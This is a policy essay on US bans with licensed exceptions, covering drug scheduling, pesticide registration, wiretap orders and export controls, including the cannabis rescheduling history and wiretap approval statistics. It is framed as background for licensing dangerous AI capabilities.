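# Bans with Licensed Exceptions: How the Exceptions Change over Time, and What This Means for Licensing Dangerous AI Capabilities

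## What a ban with licensed exceptions is, and four examples

A ban with licensed exceptions forbids an activity to everyone except those with official permission. In the United States, Congress has restricted addictive drugs, pesticides, wiretaps and exports of sensitive technology this way for about half a century or longer. Over that time, some of the permissions spread to many more people and purposes than Congress first intended, some shifted to favor the people who held them, and some barely changed. Governments and companies have recently begun to restrict some dangerous AI capabilities in a similar way. These are abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or lost control of the AI system.

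An exception is any lawful way to do what the ban forbids. A licence is an exception that someone grants to a named applicant after deciding on their case, so registrations, permits, warrants and court orders all count as licences. A blanket permission is an exception that covers a whole class of people, goods or targets without a decision on each case. The licensing authority is the agency, court or company that decides who gets an exception.

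### Allowed unless forbidden, forbidden unless allowed

Most activities are allowed unless forbidden. Anyone may start, and an official who wants to stop them has to act first and provide the evidence, which can be difficult. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration tried to lower the permitted level of benzene in workplace air, reasoning that benzene causes cancer and that any exposure therefore puts workers at risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, and that the agency had to demonstrate a significant risk, with substantial evidence, before it tightened the standard (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, *Unrules*, 2021).

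A prohibitive default reverses the order, so nobody may start without permission. The applicant acts first and carries the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence. Congress moved pesticides a long way in this direction in 1972. Manufacturers had needed to register their products since 1947, but the early law dealt mainly with labels and whether the products worked. In its history of the statute, *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the 1972 rewrite as shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

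Suppose a firm develops a spray that keeps moss off roofs, and a few biologists suspect that the runoff kills fish. In a country where new products are allowed unless forbidden, the firm can start selling the spray immediately, and shops can stock it while officials find the money for a study, run it and try to prove harm. In a country with a prohibitive default, the firm pays for the study and can't sell the spray while it runs. If the result is unclear, the spray stays on sale in the first country and off the market in the second.

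Suppose there are a hundred such products, ten of them harmful. Studies settle sixty cases correctly and leave forty unclear, four of which are harmful. The permissive country ends up with four harmful products on sale, while the prohibitive country has none but goes without thirty-six harmless ones. The first kind of mistake is a harmful approval and the second is a harmful refusal. On these numbers, the prohibitive default is the better rule only if having one harmful product on sale is more than nine times as bad as keeping one harmless product off the market (thirty-six divided by four). That is doubtful for a moss spray but easy to believe for something that could kill thousands of people.

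The arithmetic leaves out two things. First, the default affects how much evidence exists. A firm that cannot sell until it has shown safety has a reason to pay for a good study, while a firm already selling has a reason not to look, so the forty unclear cases might become twenty under a ban and sixty without one. Second, the two mistakes are not equally visible. If an approved spray kills fish, an investigator can trace the deaths to the official who approved it. A homeowner who never had the chance to buy a refused spray will not complain, so an official who fears blame may refuse more sprays than the arithmetic justifies. But the refused firm knows what it has lost and will press for a different answer.

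### Four American regimes

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers drugs that carry a risk of abuse and dependence, from heroin to prescription painkillers. The central ban, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts A*, makes it unlawful to manufacture, distribute or dispense a controlled substance "except as authorized by this subchapter". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) grants this authorisation by registering manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals, doctors and researchers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the DEA must register an applicant if doing so is consistent with the public interest, which mostly depends on whether the applicant can keep the drugs out of illegal channels. Patients do not need to register. A registered doctor decides whether they get the drug, so people the DEA has licensed hold much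 of the day-to-day power over the exception.

For pesticides, a licence covers a product. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) dates from 1947 and was rewritten in 1972, as described above. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, nobody may sell a pesticide that the EPA has not registered, apart from some narrow exemptions. The burden of proof starts with the manufacturer, which files the formula, the label and, when the agency asks for them, its test results. The EPA must then register the product if, among other things, it will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The agency may not refuse a pesticide for lack of need.

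Two statutes govern wiretapping. Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 forbids both private citizens and officials to intercept phone calls and private conversations, and Congress added electronic communications in 1986. Police and federal agents investigating a crime on a statutory list can apply to a judge for an exception, with a senior prosecutor's approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a separate process for surveillance conducted inside the United States against foreign powers and their agents. Under FISA, the federal government applies to a special court that works almost entirely in secret. In both systems the government seeks an exception to its own ban, and the person it wants to listen to is not there to object.

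The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave a permanent legal basis to export controls that presidents had maintained under emergency powers for most of the previous 25 years. The controls apply mainly to dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on exporters' applications, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy can review them. Most American exports need no licence. Exports are banned by default only for certain combinations of item, destination, user and purpose, and even there the bureau has written blanket permissions, which its regulations confusingly call "license exceptions".

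Drug control is also a patchwork, since the ban generally applies to a substance only if it is on a federal list. FIFRA, by contrast, covers pesticides as a class.

### Growth, capture and staying narrow

An exception grows when more people use it, when they use it for more purposes, or when the volume passing through it rises. These can be measured by counting licences in force, permitted uses, and kilograms, shipments or intercepted lines per year. Medical devices, which are outside the four regimes, are an extreme case. The Food and Drug Administration has a full safety review for new devices and a shorter route, known as 510(k), for devices "substantially equivalent" to one it has already cleared. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that only 1% of devices reached the market through the full review, and they quote a former head of the agency, David Kessler, who called the shorter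 route a little loophole that "became the rule". When an exception widens like this without anyone openly deciding that it should, the process is called drift.

Expanding the exceptions can also be the right response to events. In April 2020 the DEA raised its production limits for certain controlled drugs because the COVID-19 pandemic had increased the need for them. It published the change and its reason in the government's official journal.

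Capture means that a licensing authority comes to serve the people it licenses instead of the public. It is harder to measure, because a decision that pleases an applicant may also be correct. The best sign is a gap between the written test and the actual decisions: grants to applicants who did not meet the stated conditions, grants that the authority's own reviewers had advised against, or better results for well-connected applicants than for similar ones without connections. Coglianese and colleagues describe a case from 2019, under a separate statute on arms sales. Opposition in Congress was holding up Raytheon's missile sales to Saudi Arabia. The company found a lobbyist with close ties to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who arranged a meeting. A few weeks later, the State Department invoked an emergency clause that let the sales skip the usual waiting period. Coglianese and colleagues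 write that nobody had shown a real emergency. Pompeo justified the sales by citing the threat from Iran, so the sequence of events gives strong grounds for suspecting capture but does not prove it.

An exception stays narrow when the numbers of users, purposes and units hold roughly steady over many years although demand has risen. This may mean that the ban is working, or that patients are in pain without medicine or scientists have given up on a line of research. The number of licences looks the same in either case, so to tell them apart, one also needs the number of refusals, the waiting times and, if recorded, the number of qualified people who never applied. A narrow exception can also be captured by licence holders, since a firm that already has a licence often does best if its competitors cannot get one.

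### How common exceptions are in federal law

*Unrules* is the broadest attempt so far to measure exceptions in American law. Researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University had counted words that impose duties (shall, must, may not, prohibited, required) and used the totals to warn against further regulation. Coglianese and colleagues pointed out that the researchers had not counted words that lift duties. They chose five (waive, exclude, except, exempt, variance), with their inflected forms, and used a computer to count both sets of words in the main bodies of federal law. They left out some obvious candidates, such as "permit", which lifts a duty as a verb but tends to signal one as a noun. Two legally trained readers checked 150 of the words in context and found that 95% had the expected meaning.

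| Body of law | Words lifting duties | Words imposing duties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Federal Register* (the government's official journal), 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| *Code of Federal Regulations* (binding regulations), 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| *United States Code* (statutes), 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

The ratio was 1 to 6.0 in the 1,210 regulations with the largest economic effects, and 84% of these contained at least one word that lifted a duty.

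The study presents these figures as a lower bound, with good reason. One "may waive" can lift hundreds of duties, a word count misses cases where an agency quietly declines to enforce a rule, and few agencies have to publish the individual waivers they grant. But the figures may also overstate how common special treatment is, because about half of the lifting words in the regulations are "except", which often only marks where a rule stops applying. A count also cannot show how often anyone used an exception, or whether it did good or harm. It is poor evidence of growth too, because between 2005 and 2017 the lifting words in the regulations rose by about 20% and the imposing words by 23%, so the balance hardly changed. The study covers every sort of federal rule, most of them unrelated to licensing, and it shows that exceptions are widespread but not how any particular one has worked in practice.

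Its legal argument bears more directly on licences. Coglianese and colleagues divide exceptions into carveouts, which are written into the rule and lift a duty for a whole category, and dispensations, which an agency grants afterwards, case by case. Licences are dispensations, the group for which they found the weakest checks. An agency that wants to impose a duty normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and for the costliest rules it must also submit an economic analysis to the White House. Most dispensations have almost no set procedure.

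Waivers are also poorly publicized. An agency has to publish a rule to enforce it, but it can waive the rule without publishing anything, simply by not enforcing it. The three authors sampled 75 provisions in statutes and 75 in regulations that let agencies grant dispensations to businesses. Only 15% and 20% respectively called for any disclosure, and the authors could find a list of recipients for no more than a fifth.

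Courts do little to make up for this. A company under a new duty can nearly always sue, but a member of the public who objects to someone else's waiver must show a particular injury of their own, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) judges have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Few people try in any case, because a waiver benefits one firm while the loss is spread over everybody. In a short summary for the University of Oxford's law blogs, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) propose more transparency and oversight. They would keep exceptions, which they think every system of rules needs.

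Congress has corrected part of the imbalance for pesticides. The EPA must announce applications that involve a new active ingredient or a changed pattern of use, allow thirty days for comment, and release the supporting data within thirty days of registering a product. Refusing an application is still more work than approving it. The agency must give the manufacturer written reasons with the facts behind them, allow thirty days to fix the problem, and publish the refusal, which the manufacturer can then contest. Unless it finds an imminent danger, the DEA must likewise give a drug applicant notice, an opportunity for a hearing and a chance to submit a corrective plan before refusing, but it doesn't have to offer anyone a hearing before approving. These protections are fair to applicants, who may have a livelihood at stake, but over thousands of applications they probably make a busy office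 more likely to approve.

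## Deciding what the ban covers: drug schedules

The US ban covers drugs on a list in five parts, called schedules. Congress wrote the first version into the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 and let the Attorney General change it, a power that the DEA normally exercises. A drug's schedule also affects how broad the exceptions are and, for some crimes, how long the sentence is.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Third criterion | Examples |
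|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Oxycodone, fentanyl, cocaine |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, testosterone |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Valium, Xanax |
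| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Cough syrups with a little codeine |

A drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use fits none of these descriptions. The DEA's long-standing view is that it belongs in Schedule I anyway, so in practice a drug's placement there depends almost entirely on whether it has an accepted medical use. Congress did not define "accepted medical use" or "potential for abuse". After 56 years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has no definition of "potential for abuse", and the DEA has no written procedures either, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), which summarizes a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

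### How a drug gets on, moves or comes off

The ordinary procedure is the same in every direction. The DEA can start it, the health department can ask for it, and so can any "interested party" by petition. The DEA gathers what it knows and asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA writes. Both agencies work through eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
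2. the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. the history and current pattern of abuse
5. how widespread, lasting and serious the abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how strongly it causes dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the list

The health department then recommends a schedule. Its scientific and medical findings bind the DEA at this stage, and if the department recommends against controlling a new drug, the DEA may not schedule it. Otherwise the DEA publishes a proposed rule and takes comments. If someone with standing asks, it also holds a hearing before an administrative law judge, who is a DEA employee. The judge makes a recommendation, the DEA's administrator decides, and the losing side can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court. Congress set no deadline for answering a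 petition.

Formally, the health department can block an addition to the schedules. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) argues that law enforcement officials have taken over powers Congress reserved for health experts. Marks could be right despite this record, because two agencies will agree every time if one has adopted the other's test. In the cannabis case, the health department for years applied a definition of medical use that the DEA had written.

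In 1984 Congress added a faster way to schedule drugs. If the DEA finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can put a substance in Schedule I for two years and extend that by one. It considers only factors four to six and has to give thirty days' notice. The health department can comment but can't block the order. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, although a defendant can contest it at a criminal trial. The law has no equivalent process for taking a drug off the list temporarily.

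### Molecules that are not on the list

A chemist who knows which molecules are illegal can make a slightly different one. In March 2011 the DEA used its temporary scheduling power to ban five synthetic cannabinoids that shops were selling as herbal incense. In May 2013 it issued another order banning three newer ones that had replaced them. When officials list substances one by one, they ban few by mistake because they review each molecule, but they list a new drug only after enough people have taken it for them to notice.

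The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 was meant to close that gap. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, if it has a similar or stronger effect (or the seller claims or intends that it does), and if the seller means people to consume it. The law applies from the first day of sale and leaves inert lookalikes alone, because similar structure is not enough. Its weak point is that chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, so a jury decides after hearing experts on both sides, and its verdict does not settle the question for the next trial. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado threw out charges over the stimulant alpha-ethyltryptamine because the chemists disagreed and the defendants could not have known that it was covered. In 2015 the Supreme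 Court made prosecutions even harder by requiring proof that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. Sellers also learned to print "not for human consumption" on the packet.

The third answer is to ban a whole family of chemicals. In February 2018 the DEA put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I by temporary order. The order covers anything made by one or more of five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, unless the FDA has approved it or it is already on a schedule. Nobody has to show that the substance has any effect. FDA officials told the GAO that the class could include close to 24 million chemicals, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026). The ordinary procedure couldn't handle that many. The DEA asked for evaluations in April 2019, the first ones arrived in July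 2020, and Congress kept extending the order. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class permanent, with a ten-year minimum sentence for trafficking 100 grams or more. Congress does not have to consider the eight factors when it schedules drugs itself.

Class control had some effect. The GAO reported in 2021 that police encounters with fentanyl-related substances fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The American order can't account for the whole decline, because China, then the main source, imposed its own class ban in May 2019. Deaths from ordinary fentanyl also kept rising. Chemists can turn to other drug families, such as the nitazenes, which are opioids structurally unrelated to fentanyl. GovInfo, the government's publishing service, lists a 2026 House bill to make the scheduling of that family permanent too.

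A structural definition also covers some harmless or useful molecules. Research organizations warned the GAO in 2021 that people could go to prison over substances that later turn out to have little or no potential for abuse. This is a realistic worry, because small changes to an opioid can reverse its effect. Swapping one small group of atoms on oxymorphone, a strong painkiller in Schedule II, produces naloxone, the drug that paramedics use to stop overdoses. Naloxone was a controlled drug until 1974, because the 1970 act covered opium and all its derivatives as a class.

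Listing drugs one by one lets dangerous drugs through for months or years, but the mistake becomes clear when people fall ill. A class ban is fast, but its mistakes are hard to find because few people will study a molecule that is illegal to possess without a special registration. The analogue law should in principle lead to fewer mistakes of either kind, but defendants and prosecutors can't be sure what it covers until a trial is over.

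### The cannabis file, 1972 to 2026

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970, and people have been trying to move it almost ever since.

| Attempt | Began | Ended | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First petition | May 1972 | February 1994 | 21 years 9 months | Refused; court upheld refusal |
| Second petition | July 1995 | March 2001 | 5 years 8 months | Refused |
| Third petition | October 2002 | January 2013 | 10 years 3 months | Refused; court upheld refusal |
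| Petitions of 2009 and 2011 | December 2009, November 2011 | August 2016 | 6 years 8 months, 4 years 9 months | Refused |
| Review ordered by President Biden | October 2022 | Unfinished | 4 years 2 months so far | Some medical cannabis moved to Schedule III; the rest pending |

The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) filed the first petition, asking for cannabis to be taken off the list or moved to Schedule V. The DEA's predecessor refused even to accept the filing, saying that drug treaties left it no choice. Hearings started in 1986, after three court rulings against the government in 1974, 1977 and 1980. In September 1988 the DEA's own judge, Francis Young, recommended Schedule II, and fifteen months later the DEA's administrator rejected the recommendation. In 1991 a court sent part of the administrator's decision back to the agency. The agency refused again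 in 1992, using a five-part test for accepted medical use: known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies showing that the drug works, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available evidence. It decided the later petitions by the same test.

The current attempt moved faster at first. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, after almost eleven months, and the Justice Department published a proposed rule nine months later. In between, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel overruled the DEA, finding its five-part test too narrow. It accepted the health department's looser test, which depends on whether doctors widely use the drug under state programs and whether credible science supports at least one use.

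A judge cancelled the hearing in January 2025 pending an appeal, as JD Supra's *Rolling forward* explains. According to the Drug Policy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for reform, that judge retired on August 1, 2025, which left the DEA without a judge and no timetable for the appeal. On December 18, 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the rescheduling process as quickly as the law allowed.

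Four months later, on April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced part of this change, immediately moving cannabis products with FDA approval or covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the order instead relied on a power to schedule drugs as treaties require, which can be used without considering the eight factors or holding a hearing. State-licensed businesses must still register with the DEA, but through an expedited process, and a doctor's certificate under state law replaces the usual prescription. Zimmermann's *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (2026) reported that the DEA had started approving more than 900 dispensaries by the end of October.

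Opponents of rescheduling argue in a federal appeals court that the order makes a change large enough to need clear authority from Congress, and that it treats chemically identical products differently depending on who holds a licence (Ropes & Gray, *Clearing the Haze*, 2026). Cannabis companies are also suing, but over the conditions that the DEA attached (Angell, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*, 2026).

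All other cannabis remains in Schedule I while the ordinary procedure continues. A new hearing opened on June 29, 2026. Hasse reports that the DEA admitted only a few outside parties, all of them opponents of the change. The agency turned away NORML, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026). In late September the judge paused the case to consider the GAO's report, and in October he declined to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs. The last of these arrived by early November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). As of early December, the judge's recommendation still appears to be pending. The administrator will then make a decision, which will almost certainly be challenged in court.

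### Is it easier to add than to remove?

Cannabis suggests that drugs are harder to remove from the schedules than to add, but it is only one case and could mislead. The special routes mostly add drugs. Temporary orders and the analogue law can only extend the ban. A single statute in 2012 put 26 synthetic drugs in Schedule I, and the fentanyl class may contain millions of substances. Removals are much rarer. The regulation that covers opium and its derivatives now names about a dozen exceptions, including naloxone. Officials added these exceptions one at a time over five decades. Outside that group, removals include loperamide (an anti-diarrhea medicine) in 1982 and fenfluramine (now an epilepsy drug) in 2022.

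Most of these drugs, unlike cannabis, had a company with an FDA-approved product to sell. Such drugs can be rescheduled quickly. The FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabis, in June 2018. The DEA put it in Schedule V three months later and removed it from control in 2020. Marinol, a synthetic version of the main active ingredient in cannabis, moved from Schedule I to II in 1986, after its approval, and to III in 1999. The plant itself stayed in Schedule I because no company could patent it and recover the cost of trials.

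Tightening can be just as slow when a drug already has a large lawful market. In 1999 a doctor petitioned the DEA to move painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another medicine from Schedule III to Schedule II. The health department advised against the move in 2008 but changed its mind in 2013, and the move took effect in October 2014. By then these painkillers were among the most prescribed drugs in the country. So the claim that tightening is faster holds for substances that nobody sells lawfully. In general, a drug tends to stay in its schedule unless there is an emergency or an applicant with money seeks a change.

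There are two reasonable arguments for making it hard to take a drug off a schedule. The first, which the hydrocodone case supports, is that a drug released by mistake soon has patients, prescribers and manufacturers who will resist putting it back. The second is that treaties require control. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires countries to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, license its producers and control its trade. This second argument is weaker than it seemed in 1972. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2024 that placing cannabis in Schedule III would meet most of these duties, and that extra regulations, such as permits for imports and exports, could cover the rest. The Justice Department has since used its treaty power to loosen control.

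The main criticism is that the test for leaving Schedule I demands evidence that the ban makes hard to collect. The DEA's five-part test required well-controlled trials, but running one on a Schedule I drug takes special permission. Medical practice in states whose programs violated federal law broke the deadlock for cannabis. A drug with no such programs can't follow the same path, and the path may be narrow even for cannabis. The FDA told the GAO that its two-part test was never meant to be the standard, according to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026).

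A ban can also lose its force while the schedules stay the same. Nearly every state now allows some medical use of cannabis. Since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop state medical programs, and recent administrations have made little effort to prosecute recreational sales that state law permits. Millions of people bought cannabis from shops while it stayed in Schedule I. Because this drift happened outside the licensing system, the DEA had no register of the sellers and no license conditions to enforce against them.

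The evidence supports defining a ban broadly where people can easily make close substitutes, as long as anything the definition catches by mistake can be removed quickly. The authority should have a deadline for answering removal requests and should ask only for proof that petitioners can lawfully gather. People without a commercial interest should be able to make these requests, because otherwise only products with a rich sponsor will leave the list.

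## Writing the test and choosing who applies it: wiretap orders

The ban on wiretapping covers almost everyone who secretly listens to other people's conversations, so its scope causes less trouble than the scope of the drug laws. The main difficulty is deciding what police must show to qualify for the exception, and who judges whether they have shown it.

An earlier ban failed because of its wording, as Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019) recount in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*. The Communications Act of 1934 barred people from intercepting and divulging messages, and in 1937 the Supreme Court held that this applied to federal agents too. In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress that the act prohibited only the divulging, so the Justice Department could go on tapping phones for intelligence. Federal agents ran six wiretaps in 1940 and 517 in 1944. By 1967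 President Johnson wanted to outlaw all wiretapping except where national security was at stake. Congress instead licensed it the next year by passing Title III, mainly to fight organized crime.

### What police must show

Suppose detectives believe that the owner of a tire shop sells heroin by phone. Drug dealing is on the statutory list of crimes that can justify a wiretap, so once a senior prosecutor approves, they can take a sworn application to a judge. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they need probable cause (facts that make a claim reasonably likely) to believe that the owner is selling heroin, that the wiretap will pick up conversations about it, and that he uses this particular phone for it.

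They must also show necessity. The judge has to find that normal methods have failed, or that they reasonably appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous to try. The detectives might describe an informant who backed out and a stakeout that the owner spotted. They also have to disclose any earlier applications they know of involving the same people or phones, which makes it harder to try one judge after another until one approves.

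The order lasts at most thirty days, and ends sooner if the detectives get what they were after. To extend it, they must reapply and report their results so far. They must also follow a rule called minimization, which requires them to avoid listening to conversations unrelated to the case, such as the phone owner's calls to his mother. In an emergency, specially designated officers can start without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the recordings count as illegally obtained.

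Within ninety days of the end of the wiretap, the judge must have notice sent to the people named in the order, although the judge can postpone this for good cause. Another section of the U.S. Code (2024) bars courts, grand juries, agencies and legislative committees from receiving evidence from an unlawful interception, a remedy lawyers call suppression. Prosecutors who want to play the recordings at trial must give the defense a copy of the application at least ten days before, so that the defense can seek suppression.

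### How the limits held up

Granick and colleagues argue that most of these limits weakened over the following fifty years. Three of the four were lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign against surveillance, so they are not neutral. But their evidence is mostly statutes, court rulings and official counts that anyone can check.

In 1968 the list had 24 categories of offense, nearly all of them connected to national security or organized crime. Granick and colleagues count 31 later amendments, which added offenses including mail fraud, false statements on passport applications and the theft of medical products. Such counts are only a rough measure of growth, since at least one of the 34 amending acts now listed in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the latest from 2022, only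 corrected the grammar. A single change in 1986 probably widened the exception more than most of the others together. When Congress extended Title III to electronic communications, it allowed police to intercept them for any federal felony, with the approval of any government attorney.

Congress openly decided on each of these additions, although it never voted on the list as a whole. The additions explain little of the rise in wiretapping, because drug dealing was eligible from the start and narcotics was the main offense in 81% of the wiretaps that judges approved in 2007.

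The necessity requirement did loosen over time. Appeals courts have held that police need not treat a wiretap as a last resort, and that the government's burden "is not great". One court said that investigators need only seriously consider other methods and tell the judge why they expect those methods to fall short. Granick and colleagues conclude that the requirement prompts investigators to reflect but seldom stops them. The courts can fairly answer that Congress never required police to exhaust every alternative. It let them skip any method that reasonably appeared unlikely to work, and an experienced detective can say that about most methods in most drug cases. The U.S. Department of Justice does instruct prosecutors to discuss the alternatives in detail in its *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*.

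Cost may limit wiretaps more than the legal test does. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, so an investigator with a cheaper way to get the evidence has good reason to use it. This limit would disappear if wiretapping became cheap.

The minimization requirement also weakened. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents had recorded virtually all of the target's calls, although only 40% concerned the investigation. The Supreme Court let the evidence stand, holding that judges should ask whether the agents' conduct was reasonable in the circumstances, not whether they had tried in good faith to comply. Texts and emails weakened the requirement further. An agent can stop listening to an irrelevant call but has to read an email to know that it is irrelevant, so police generally collect everything and have a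 designated officer sort it afterwards. Granick and colleagues found no authority that settles what police must then do with the irrelevant messages.

The judge must notify the people named in an order but can choose whether to tell anyone else. In one series of California wiretaps reported in 2018, police intercepted the communications of 1,739 people, and 345 of them received notice. More people may have received notice after the state's count.

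Suppression was supposed to give police a reason to follow the other rules. The Supreme Court has limited it to breaches of the requirements most central to Congress's purpose. Some appeals courts also excuse violations that officers committed in good faith, while others hold that Title III doesn't allow this. Suppression under Title III has never applied to electronic communications. According to the Senate's report on the 1986 law, Congress left them out after discussions with the Justice Department, whose agents and prosecutors the remedy is meant to restrain. A defendant can still seek to exclude an email by arguing that police violated the Constitution when they read it, but not merely because they broke the statute's rules.

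The timing of these rulings probably contributed to the drift. A court usually considers whether police followed Title III when a defendant asks it to throw out recordings that show his guilt. The judge then weighs a lapse in procedure against evidence that, for example, the defendant sold drugs. The people whom police overheard by accident are not in court, and many don't know they were overheard.

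The thirty-day limit has held up best. Judges can extend an order repeatedly, and one in Queens, New York, ran for 913 days after thirty extensions, but the average wiretap in 2025 was in operation for 47 days. Lawyers can't argue about what "thirty" means as they could about "minimize" and "unlikely to succeed", which the courts, over several decades, came to read in ways that police could meet without much trouble.

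Many people in law enforcement see the record differently. In 1962 the district attorney of New York told Congress that without wiretaps his office could not have convicted leading underworld figures. Title III also set up a National Wiretap Commission, which reported in 1976. Its majority called electronic surveillance indispensable and found that the procedural requirements had effectively limited invasions of privacy. It also thought wiretaps would be useful against federal crimes not yet on the list. A substantial minority concluded from the same evidence that wiretaps had succeeded in only a limited number of cases, had discouraged ordinary detective work and had still invaded privacy substantially. The commission's report covered the first eight years of Title III, before most of the rulings that Granick and colleagues criticize.

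### How many wiretaps

Granick and colleagues compiled these figures from official reports. They cover federal and state wiretaps for criminal investigations.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Average communications intercepted per wiretap | Of which incriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 626 | 658 | 268 |
| 1987 | 673 | 1,299 | 230 |
| 1997 | 1,186 | 2,081 | 418 |
| 2007 | 2,208 | 3,106 | 920 |
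| 2017 | 3,813 | 5,989 | 1,178 |

The average wiretap picked up 390 non-incriminating communications in 1977 and 4,811 in 2017. Some of that increase comes from texting, because one text message counts as much as an hour-long call. The number of wiretaps, which isn't affected by this way of counting, rose sixfold in forty years.

The number of authorized wiretaps has since fallen. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015* (2016) lists 4,148 authorized wiretaps and no denials. In 2025 judges authorized 1,735, 58% fewer than in 2015 and 24% fewer than in 2024. The Administrative Office gives reasons only for the drop from 2024 to 2025. The DEA went from 1,157 wiretaps to 416, and said it had cleared a historic backlog in 2024 and was back to its normal level. The investigations branch of the Department of Homeland Security went from 133 to 23, and blamed government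 shutdowns, changed enforcement priorities and staff losses.

None of these reasons involves stricter judges. Encryption may explain part of the longer decline. Police reported encryption in 13 wiretaps in 2015. In 2025 they reported it in 525 and failed to decipher the messages in 486. A wiretap that yields unreadable text isn't worth $90,000, so detectives have probably turned to other methods, such as searching the phone.

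The official totals may also be too low. According to analyses that Granick and colleagues cite, four phone companies reported carrying out about three times as many wiretaps as the courts counted for the whole country. One order can cover several phones, which might explain some of the gap. The Administrative Office also leaves out any report that fails its data checks.

### What an approval rate measures

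Between 2005 and 2015, federal and state judges received 30,694 applications for criminal wiretaps and refused eight, or about one in 3,800, according to the yearly totals in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*. It is hard to tell whether this low rate reflects lax review without knowing what happened before the applications reached a judge. Information published by the secret court that hears FISA applications shows why.

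To get an order from that court, the government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. One federal judge decides, and only the government appears. These figures exclude surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702, which needs no individual order. The government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court can then raise questions, and the government can revise the application, withdraw it or file a final version.

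The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported two sets of figures for 2025 to Congress. The first covers the 254 final applications the department filed, and lists no denials. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and the department gave no outcome for the other four, which asked only for physical searches. The second set, from the court's administrators, covers 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 100 of them, or 39%.

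| What counts as approval, 2025 | Applications | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final application for electronic surveillance approved | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| Proposed application not denied in full | 254 of 257 | 99% |
| Final application approved without changes by the court | 242 of 250 | 97% |
| Proposed application with no part denied | 239 of 257 | 93% |
| Proposed application granted exactly as proposed | 157 of 257 | 61% |

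All five rates describe the same court in the same year. The count of final applications leaves out the bargaining, including any application the government withdrew after learning that the court would refuse it. The count of proposed applications includes the bargaining but doesn't show how much it mattered, since a modification could be anything from a corrected date to a much narrower order. A high rate of changes could mean the judges are strict, or that the government's lawyers have become careless because they expect the court to fix their drafts.

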